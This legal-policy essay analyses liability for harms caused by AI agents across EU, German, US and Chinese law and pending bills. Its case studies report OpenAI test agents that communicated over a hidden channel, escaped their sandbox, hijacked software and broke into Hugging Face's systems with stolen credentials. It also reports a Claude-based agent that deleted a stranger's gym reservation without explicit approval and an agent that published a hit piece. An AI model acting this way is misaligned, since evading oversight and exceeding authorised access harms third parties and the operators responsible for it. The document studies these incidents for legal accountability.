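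OpenAI had received several warnings. According to its later technical report, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some agents reaching the internet without permission (OpenAI). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July agents overloaded the package software, and investigators discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the software offline, fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents began getting out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

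### Other victims and official inquiries

The agents also used accounts on four other services. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and used it as a base for the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

This was not the only such incident. According to RMIT's *Anthropic's Claude hacks outside companies*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing. Later disclosures about OpenAI's agents involved Australian government websites and RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

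OpenAI shut down the research model and brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour independently. Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring the year before on condition that the company made commitments about security.

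Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, but a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST wants an injunction and no damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

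### Whether anyone committed a primary wrong

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. The British statute, which dates from 1990, is less straightforward to apply if OpenAI was only negligent or reckless, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, which adds that carelessly releasing a dangerous system may not be an offence.

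Other laws protect an owner against a result, regardless of anyone's state of mind. A German court could probably treat software that enters a company's servers and copies its files as an interference, much like rubble from a neighbour's property landing on the owner's land.

A claim based on the result therefore has a primary wrong to rest on, but a claim based on a hacking statute probably does not. Aiding and abetting would not help Hugging Face either, because there was no human hacker for OpenAI to aid. Most of the several ways around this difficulty make OpenAI the wrongdoer rather than a contributor.

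### The agents as OpenAI's tools

LASST's complaint treats the agents as OpenAI's tools, asserting that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI built the models, set the task, removed the safeguards and ran the test on its own computers. California law also bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

Treating the agents as tools makes the break-in OpenAI's act, but it doesn't make the break-in intentional. Similarly, a golfer can hit a ball through a window without meaning to break it. The California rule has the same limit, because it removes a defense but does not prove the knowledge that the state's anti-hacking law requires.

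LASST has tried to fill this gap with two allegations. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered without permission, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". A person is willfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it.

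The warnings in May and June partly support this allegation, since staff knew that agents were getting around restrictions. But the staff investigated the alarms, and in July they took the software offline and reported the flaw to its maker. People who are trying not to know something don't usually do that. Unless LASST finds evidence that someone expected the agents to attack another company, the episode looks more like poor judgment than wilful blindness.

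The requested injunction has a similar weakness. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. If only human knowledge counts, another accidental escape would not violate this part of the order. LASST's request to prohibit unfair business practices may be more useful, because a court could apply it to how OpenAI runs its tests without deciding what anybody knew about a particular intrusion.

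### A claim for carelessness

Negligence requires neither intent nor a second wrongdoer. According to Freshfields, the English statement on AI harms describes a developer or deployer as "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's foreseeable autonomous acts. Pinsent Masons adds that the statement focuses on human decisions around an AI, such as how a company tests it. OpenAI made several such decisions, including to continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July.

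A common way to judge them is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose pausing the test until the network was secure would have cost OpenAI $300,000 in delayed research. If the June alarm indicated a 5% chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $10 million, the expected harm was $500,000, so a careful company would have paused.

OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that nobody knew about the flaw through which the agents escaped. To be liable, a company usually needs to have been able to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact route. The test was meant to make models hack, and agents had already got out through other flaws in the same software.

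A better defence would be that Hugging Face's loss was purely financial. Courts in England and many American states are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money, without injury or damage to property. Hugging Face paid for staff time, outside specialists, new credentials and rebuilt servers, and a court might well classify most of this as purely financial loss. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was itself careless. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its earlier alerts were slower.

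Proving what happened would be easier here than for a hotel harmed by a false review, which will rarely have such detailed evidence. A court could establish what the agents had done by combining Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events with OpenAI's records of its test. Herbosch disputes the widespread view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules, and this incident supports him on causation.

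### OpenAI as a direct disturber

If a German court followed the Munich ruling on AI Overviews, it could treat OpenAI as a direct disturber, whose own conduct causes the interference. The case against OpenAI would be easier than the one against Google because no user typed a question, no other company deployed the agents, and OpenAI alone controlled the system. Hugging Face would not have to prove intent or carelessness to get an injunction.

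Shutting down the model that did most of the damage, as OpenAI has done, is not enough to remove the danger of repetition, though OpenAI might argue that it is. According to OpenAI's own report, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to part of the company's network on 19 July.

It is harder to say what an injunction would require. Google can compare its overviews with a list of prohibited claims, but an order to keep all agents out of Hugging Face's systems would not specify which precautions to take. OpenAI could improve its monitoring or even abandon hacking tests, but it would not know whether it had done enough until a court considered whether to fine it for another intrusion. The injunction would also protect only Hugging Face, although the next agents might enter someone else's servers.

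### The agents' apparent intent

An AI can behave as if it had a purpose, and the law could attribute that purpose to the company behind it. Jones Walker describes a paper in which Gervais and Nay separate an AI's legal status from attribution, which assigns intent and responsibility. They would reserve legal personhood for humans and entities the law designates as persons, but argue that courts can attribute an AI's conduct to developers, deployers or users without making the AI a person.

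The law already uses a similar fiction for companies, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge to them. The agents' conduct would also provide plenty of evidence of intent. They looked for credentials, used them to get past access controls and shared the results with other agents. If employees had done this, few judges would doubt that they meant to get in.

The agents do not seem to have been trying to damage anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that the agent had simulated rather than run every potentially destructive command of one type. That might reduce a sentence, but it would be a weak defence, because hacking laws generally concern unauthorised access, which someone can intend without intending harm.

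The number of agents also makes intent harder to establish. According to LASST's complaint, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent might find a credential and another might use it without any record of where it came from. A court would have to decide whether to look for intent in a single agent or in the combined actions of hundreds.

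A more fundamental objection is that an employee who hacks a competitor, unlike an AI agent, is a person who could have refused and whom the state can punish. If patterns in a model's output could make a company guilty of an intentional crime, the company might be convicted even though every human involved had been careful. That would in effect be strict liability, which legislators can enact openly if they want it, as several bills would. Attributed intent is therefore easier to justify in a claim for compensation than in a criminal trial.

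Negligence is the most convincing basis for compensating Hugging Face, although the rule on financial loss may defeat part of the claim. For an order to stop, direct disturber liability fits better because it doesn't require proof of an agent's or employee's state of mind. Contributor liability adds little against OpenAI, but it fits the services that the agents used, such as the one where they stored stolen credentials in somebody else's account. Such a service helped the intrusion unintentionally and could remove the material once notified.

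### An agent that wanted a gym class

The developer is much closer to being a contributor when a customer deploys the agent. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes an Australian man called Andrew who used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, with Anthropic's Claude. He wanted a place in a popular gym class and was fourth on the waiting list. The agent discovered that the gym's software did not check whose reservations the agent was cancelling, and it removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to undo this, but it could not, and it reported that the stranger would have to rejoin at the back.

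Accounts differ on whether Andrew had asked for this. The Australian broadcaster ABC, which broke the story in August 2026, reported that the agent had cancelled the reservation before he asked whether it could move him to the top. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had explicitly asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, said that Andrew "didn't explicitly approve" the removal (ASD (2026)).

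AInauten News' *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause* (2026) summarises the view of Jeannie Paterson, an Australian professor, that whoever deploys an agent should be responsible even for unintended harm, because such harm is foreseeable. This is a sensible starting point, but OpenAI could foresee harm much more easily than Andrew could. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, and they chose a target outside the test, whereas Andrew had asked for a place in a class.

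In the gym booking case, the lawyer Hayden Delaney said that parties other than Andrew, the user, might be responsible. Andrew could blame Anthropic, which developed the model, Anthropic could blame the designer of the OpenClaw agent software, and all of them could blame the operator of the gym's vulnerable booking system. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, so it had nobody else to blame.

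Anthropic did not make OpenClaw, but it had some control over how people used Claude with it. In April it had cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw because of the cost. It could also restrict access to prevent harm, so a German court could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had a review duty. That duty would probably have been small before anyone reported the problem, because Anthropic could hardly have known about a gap in one gym's booking system, and the gym's software supplier could close it by adding one check.

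A lawsuit would make no sense for the person who lost a place in a class. Even if the place was worth €20, a lawyer's letter would cost many times that, and nobody seems to have told the person what happened. If agents did the same to a million people, the harm would total €20 million, but there might still be no claims.

### Five days with nobody to notify

The person on the waiting list did not know there was anything to complain about. Hugging Face knew what had happened but not who was responsible. It could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight model, in which case there might be no company with records to search.

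On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI did not investigate further until 19 July, when an alarm about its internal network led it to do so. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The public learned of OpenAI's connection to the break-in the next day.

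A duty that begins with a notice would have achieved nothing during the delay. Hugging Face had contained the attack on its own, so the delay did not prolong it. But OpenAI's hacking tests continued until after the alarm on 19 July, and other companies' systems remained at risk.

Safeguards on commercial AI models also made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with these models, but the safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

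Five days is probably short for this kind of gap. OpenAI had the relevant records and admitted what it found, although California's frontier AI law did not require it to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. LASST then quoted OpenAI's account in its complaint. Another company might decide it is better off saying nothing, especially if it thinks nobody else could trace the agents.

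Agent identifiers might help victims find the responsible company, but agents that act through other people's accounts may not display them. In such cases, requiring developers to search their own records after a public report would be more reliable. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July described agents that seemed to run on software for security research. OpenAI was running hacking tests at the time and had caught its agents breaking out of their restrictions less than two weeks earlier. It found the connection about a day after it started looking, so a search on 17 July might have identified the agents by 18 July.

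## Laws and bills that make developers pay without fault

Under contributor duties, the victim bears the loss if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability shifts that loss to the developer. The European Union is about to apply a form of strict liability to software, and members of the US Congress have proposed other forms for AI agents.

### Software as a product in the EU

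The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces European rules from 1985 that were written with physical goods in mind. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Older models stay under the old rules unless their developers modify them substantially. But developers release new models so often that most agents will probably come under the new rules soon.

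The Directive defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. This largely settles in Europe whether software is a product or a service, which is still disputed in the United States.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can learn after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

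Suppose a user asks an agent to free up cloud storage, and it deletes ten years of family photos. The developer had tested the agent on a million such requests without a loss. Under the German review duty, that testing might well be a complete defence. Under the Directive, a court would ask what users can expect of the agent, regardless of how careful the developer was, and they can surely expect it not to destroy photos they never mentioned.

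Liability is still not automatic. If the agent had listed the photos and the user had confirmed the deletion without reading the list, the agent might have been as safe as anyone could expect. The parties can therefore argue about which safeguards an agent should have, as in a negligence case, but they argue about the product rather than the developer's conduct.

Manufacturers also keep a "development-risk" defence, which frees them from liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. This could matter a great deal for AI, because nobody can inspect a model and predict everything it will do. However, courts apply the most advanced knowledge available, not just what the company knew.

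In 1995 the BGH refused the defence to a mineral water company whose returnable bottle had exploded and injured a child. The company may have had no way to find the tiny crack in that bottle, but the industry knew that some bottles had them. A developer likewise knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, even if it can't predict which request will cause this. The comparison is not exact, because a cracked bottle differs from its design, whereas every copy of a model is the same. The defence seems most plausible for a kind of failure that no researcher had seen in any model.

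### Who pays, and for whose conduct

The manufacturers of the finished product and of any defective component are both liable. If the start-up's agent deletes the photos because of a flaw in the laboratory's model, the user can claim the whole loss from either company. The laboratory can defend itself by showing that the start-up's design was to blame. A travel agency that merely uses the agent is not a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it markets the agent under its own name. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

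Article 13 departs furthest from contributor liability. A manufacturer owes the victim just as much when a third party's act also helped cause the damage. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page that cause an agent to wipe the user's private laptop. In Germany, an indirect disturber would owe no damages. Under the Directive, if users could expect the agent to resist such instructions, the developer pays for the entire loss and can then try to recover the money from the attacker. The developer may owe less if the victim was also at fault, for instance by never installing a security update.

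Victims also get help with proof. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory safety rules or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. A developer may gain little by keeping no logs, because missing records can help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult.

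Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a model and a start-up builds it into a paid agent, the start-up is liable for the model's defects and the volunteer is not. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its cloud service would find it hard to argue that the release is non-commercial. The model's licence may also be too restrictive to count as open source.

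### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The Directive excludes professional data and property that the victim uses only for work. If the deleted photos were a wedding photographer's archive, the photographer would have no claim under the Directive.

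Under the Directive, pure financial loss, a damaged reputation or an infringed copyright does not trigger liability by itself. The hotel in Lisbon, which lost only bookings, and the plumber, who lost customers and reputation, would have no claim. Hugging Face could not use the Directive at all after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because it is a company. A woman shown undressed in an image Grok generated might have a claim if the image made her ill, but she would have to convince a court that an image generator is defective when it endangers the people it depicts. Europe's strict liability rule therefore covers very few of the wrongs on which courts have tested contributor duties for AI.

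Liability without fault might also not cover bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper itself. The new Directive's recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. A chatbot's developer would cite the ruling and the recitals if a user followed bad medical advice. The user could answer that the software that produced the advice is a product, and that a medical chatbot that gives dangerous answers is not safe. There is less room for this dispute when an agent takes an action, such as deleting a file, because the action is not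 information.

People with losses outside the Directive have to rely on national law, which usually requires fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help them. It would not have introduced strict liability. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's behavior. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal would have helped the hotel and the plumber more than the owner of the family photos, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

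The German government approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. The bill follows the Directive closely, because member states may depart from the Directive only where it allows them to. The bill keeps the development-risk defence but abolishes the €85 million ceiling on liability for injuries caused by the same defect. Removing the ceiling matters for AI because one flaw in a model can affect very many people. The bill also abolishes the rule that victims must bear the first €500 of any property damage, which is probably more than many of the losses agents cause.

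### Bills in the US Congress

The Trump administration says it wants developers to pay for the harm their AI causes, but it does not want new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. But *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) points out that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful its developer has to be.

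Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in October 2026 that Targeted News Service calls the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability.

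On 19 November 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Act would also require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government could impose civil penalties and, in an emergency, stop a dangerous model. States could pass stricter laws. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text in November, and most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

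Liability for unintended actions would remove the need to prove intent, which is the main obstacle in the hacking statutes. Limiting this liability to third parties would help the hotel in Lisbon but not a user whose photos the agent deletes. One reason for the limit is that the user, unlike the hotel, chose the agent.

Whether the rule amounts to strict liability depends on the defences in the final bill. If a developer could avoid liability by showing that it had followed an approved safety framework, the rule would be much closer to negligence. Whether the bill covers financial loss is just as important, because a bill that covered only injuries and damaged property would do little about agents that mostly act online.

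A competing Senate bill would still require fault. Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness could be harder to prove than ordinary negligence because it requires more than carelessness. Stanciuc instead describes the standard as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill, which Hawley sponsors with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would also impose criminal liability for hacking.

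The AI LEAD Act of 2025 is the nearest American equivalent to the European Directive. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A developer could be liable for defective design or failure to warn, among other grounds, according to the committee's longer explanation. Product liability on these grounds is not always strict, because the usual test for defective design is close to negligence.

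The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for the states that goes further for the worst cases. It classifies developing, training and releasing the most powerful models as an abnormally dangerous activity and imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. According to the institute's summary, the bill also voids contracts that require business customers to cover the developer's liability, so a laboratory could not pass the cost to a start-up even if the start-up were better placed to prevent the harm.

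A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute uses product liability. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts would decide whether a model is defective by looking at its human control mechanisms, its safety protocols and how rigorously the developer tested it before release. A developer's safeguards could therefore affect whether it is liable, whereas under the first bill they would only make a catastrophe less likely.

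### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI

American courts could impose strict liability without a new statute, as they already do for activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists the factors courts consider: how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how unusual it is. Some of these factors favour strict liability for the most powerful models, because only a few companies develop them and the potential harm is large. But courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to do so for AI if they see it as socially useful.

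The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which AI developers would pay for harm their models cause even if they were not at fault. In a negligence case, a court normally asks whether the developer neglected a particular precaution, such as a filter or a further test. Weil objects that there may be no precaution that makes an advanced model safe, because nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A developer could then use every known safeguard, release a dangerous model and owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

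Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changing the law so that companies are liable for what their systems do. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This claim is stronger than the English statement on AI harms supports, because under that statement carelessness about a foreseeable act is enough for liability. The claim is more accurate for American cases in which the victim lost only money.

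Opponents say that strict liability would hold back innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group where Weil has been a senior fellow, replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and that a valuable product should earn enough to cover this. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier worries more about small developers, who would face different liability rules in each state, and also thinks that safety norms for AI are still too new for courts to apply. Weil (2025) disagrees with Frazier in *The Case for AI Liability*. Strict liability avoids the problem with norms, because a court that doesn't examine the developer's care doesn't need a standard of care, but it doesn't help a start-up that can't afford the damages.

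Even a large developer can't pay for a catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law can't give a company the right financial incentive to avoid harm on this scale, and that regulation has to do so.

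In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that existing tort law deters very large harms too little but denies that this is unavoidable. Weil proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. A court would award them in a smaller case if the incident showed that a catastrophe had been a real possibility. In the example, the developer leaves $450 million of expected harm out of its calculation. If the same flaw is likely to cause three smaller incidents that reach court, the developer would have to pay $150 million in punitive damages for each.

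The numbers behind this answer are hard to defend in court, because nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If each incident did $5 million of damage, the award in the example would be thirty times the compensation. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

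### Negligence with a malfunction rule

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that many legal rules depend on intent, which AI programs lack. They argue that companies should not escape liability by using a program in place of a person. In their view, anyone who acts through an agent without intentions should have to meet an objective standard, such as reasonable care or, in some cases, strict liability. They mainly recommend negligence, because it is flexible enough for new problems and can cover both designers and users.

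Ayres and Balkin apply this idea to wrongs that the European Directive leaves out. In defamation law, American courts often require proof of what a journalist knew, to protect free discussion. A program can't be intimidated out of speaking, so they would treat a chatbot that defames the plumber more like a badly designed product. In copyright law, a company that takes a set of reasonable steps to prevent infringing outputs would have a defence, and courts would not examine every output separately. This resembles the German review duty, except that the company would have to act before anyone complained.

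*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, also a law professor at Yale, gives the most detailed defence of negligence. Ramakrishnan observes that general-purpose models can harm people in ways that the specialised rules do not cover. Product liability usually requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover a model that escapes from a company's own tests, a model stolen from poorly secured servers, or many open-source releases. Negligence covers all of these, because everyone has a general duty not to injure others through carelessness.

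Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it doesn't account for benefits to people who never pay the developer. A model that finds software flaws can protect millions of computers, but a criminal can also use it to attack them. If the developer has to pay for every attack but earns nothing from most of the protection, it may withhold the model or remove its most useful abilities. This answers the claim that the developer of a valuable product can afford strict liability, since the value may go to other people. The objection is weaker for a booking agent, because its customers pay for most of its value.

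Ramakrishnan wants courts to correct two weaknesses in ordinary negligence law. The first is a "remedial black hole". Suppose a careless developer's sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Nobody is liable, because the customer has lost only money, which negligence law rarely compensates. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. A careless developer would then have to compensate the customer, though it would not be guilty of fraud. Hugging Face could use the same argument, and perhaps so could the hotel in Lisbon.

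The second weakness is that a victim normally has to identify the precaution that the developer neglected, which can require expert witnesses and years of litigation. Under Ramakrishnan's *malfunction doctrine*, a jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone, for example if a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide or an agent does something closely analogous to a crime. A stricter version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

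This brings negligence close to the European Directive, under which courts presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, however, the developer of the agent that deleted the photos could still win by showing how thoroughly it had tested the agent, while under the Directive it would have to show that the agent was not defective. Ramakrishnan's rule would also cover financial losses that the Directive excludes, so the hotel would do better under a well-developed law of negligence than under Europe's strict liability.

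Ramakrishnan also warns that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models. The problem may be worse under negligence, because an internal test that revealed a danger can prove that the company knew about it. Under strict liability the victim doesn't need that proof, though the test could still help show what caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that the government or independent experts should check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

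### Contracts in place of lawsuits

The policy analyst Dean Ball is more sceptical of tort law. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that American software flourished because its makers were hard to sue. Rocket launches and COVID vaccines also had protection from lawsuits. Ball adds that courts that begin to hold a technology's makers liable tend to erode the original rule's limits. Judges rather than legislatures created most of America's strict liability for products.

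The history is a good reason to draft a liability statute carefully, but the comparison with vaccines is less persuasive. American regulators examine vaccines before the public gets them, and people seriously injured by a COVID vaccine can apply to a government compensation programme. AI developers would be asking for protection from liability without either prior examination or a compensation programme.

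Ball would rely mainly on contracts, which a developer's AI and a customer's AI would negotiate for each use, so a florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. The contracts could include payments to third parties whom the agent harms, and in return developers would be immune from tort claims. Ball sees this as fairer than lawsuits, in which a few lucky claimants win huge sums and most get nothing.

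The system works best for harm between the developer and its customer. The hotel in Lisbon has no part in the negotiation, and neither the travel agency nor the start-up has much reason to bargain for the hotel's benefit. A reader commenting on the essay made a similar objection, that the liability debate is mainly about injured people who have no contract with the developer. Lawmakers could require a minimum payment to outsiders, as Ball suggests they could for users. But they would have to decide which harms deserve payment and how much, which are questions tort law already addresses.

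Ball concedes that contracts would not cover catastrophes and thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore losses too large to imagine. A collective insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear power might help eventually. Ball does not entirely reject the common law. Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would "clarify and reinforce the common law" and establish a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules.

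One of the compromises in Ball's essay is closer to contributor duties than to strict liability. The industry or an independent body would set safety and security standards, and a developer that met them could not be held liable. A start-up that believed it had a better method could ignore the standards and rely on insurance. The family whose photos disappeared would get nothing from a developer that had complied. The standards would therefore have to be demanding, and somebody would have to update them whenever agents gained new abilities.

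## The safeguards each regime would require of an agent developer

Ball's compromise would protect developers that meet a set of standards, and the German review duty protects those that take reasonable precautions. Both rules are hard to follow until someone specifies which precautions an agent needs. A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare what each law requires.

The owner of a bicycle shop uses a sales agent that a small firm built on a large developer's model. She tells it to win more customers. The agent copies a photograph from a competitor's website and sends it in 5,000 e-mails that falsely call the competitor a fraud. The competitor notifies the developer, which runs the model on its own servers. A week later, a repair shop's agent, which a different firm built on the same model, repeats the accusation and uses the same photograph.

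*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar reported case. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal "hit piece" after its code was rejected. The operator had given the agent broad freedom to write code and blog posts, and had not read the post before it went online.

### What the developer owes, and when

The table shows what the model's developer would owe the competitor. The two copyright rows concern the photograph, and the others concern the accusation.

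| Rule | Before the notice | After the notice | After the repetition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German law, developer as indirect disturber | Nothing, except perhaps a very easy precaution | Check the claim and take reasonable steps | In breach if a reasonable step would have prevented it | Order |
| German law, developer as direct disturber | Stop (strict reading) or nothing (lenient reading) | Stop | Stop, however careful it was | Order; damages only with fault |
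| EU copyright law, if the platform rule applies | Usually nothing | Block the photograph promptly | In breach if it failed to block it | Order; damages with fault |
| US copyright law after *Cox* | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless it encouraged the copying | Usually neither |
| US defamation law | Probably nothing | Unsettled; block the claim under Volokh's proposal | Possibly liable if it did not | Damages; orders are rare |
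| Negligence | Reasonable care against foreseeable acts | More care, since a repetition is now foreseeable | In breach if it did too little | Damages, but seldom for purely financial loss |
| Digital Services Act | Nothing, as it is probably not a host | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |
| Chinese law | The industry's usual safeguards | Necessary measures against the claim | Liable if it neglected them | Order and damages |
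| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Payment for the harm, if the final bill covers it | The same | The same | Damages |

The Take It Down Act is missing because the e-mails contain no intimate images.

A German court would be less likely to treat this developer as a direct disturber than to treat Google as one, because another company offered the sales agent to the shop. If the developer is an indirect disturber, the competitor normally pays for its own first warning letter. The competitor can recover the cost of a second one if the developer neglected its duty in the meantime.

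The result for the photograph also depends on the developer's role. *Infringing AI*, a study of international, EU and UK copyright law, concludes that developers could be secondary or even primary infringers, depending on the facts. In the United States, the competitor could still claim vicarious liability but would have to show that the developer profited directly from the copying.

American defamation law is harder to predict. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue that liability and Section 230 immunity both depend on a system's technical design. A tool that only quotes web pages presumably has a better claim to immunity than an agent that invents an accusation. They also see many obstacles to holding anyone liable for a model's words, including the need to prove a state of mind.

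Chinese courts have said more about what a careful company does. Song and Wang report that in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court cleared a company whose AI had produced false information. The company had used common industry measures to improve accuracy and warned users about errors. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, companies in China have so far defended themselves successfully with filters, takedown procedures and repeated warnings. A warning to the shop owner should count for less here, because the people who received the e-mails never saw it.

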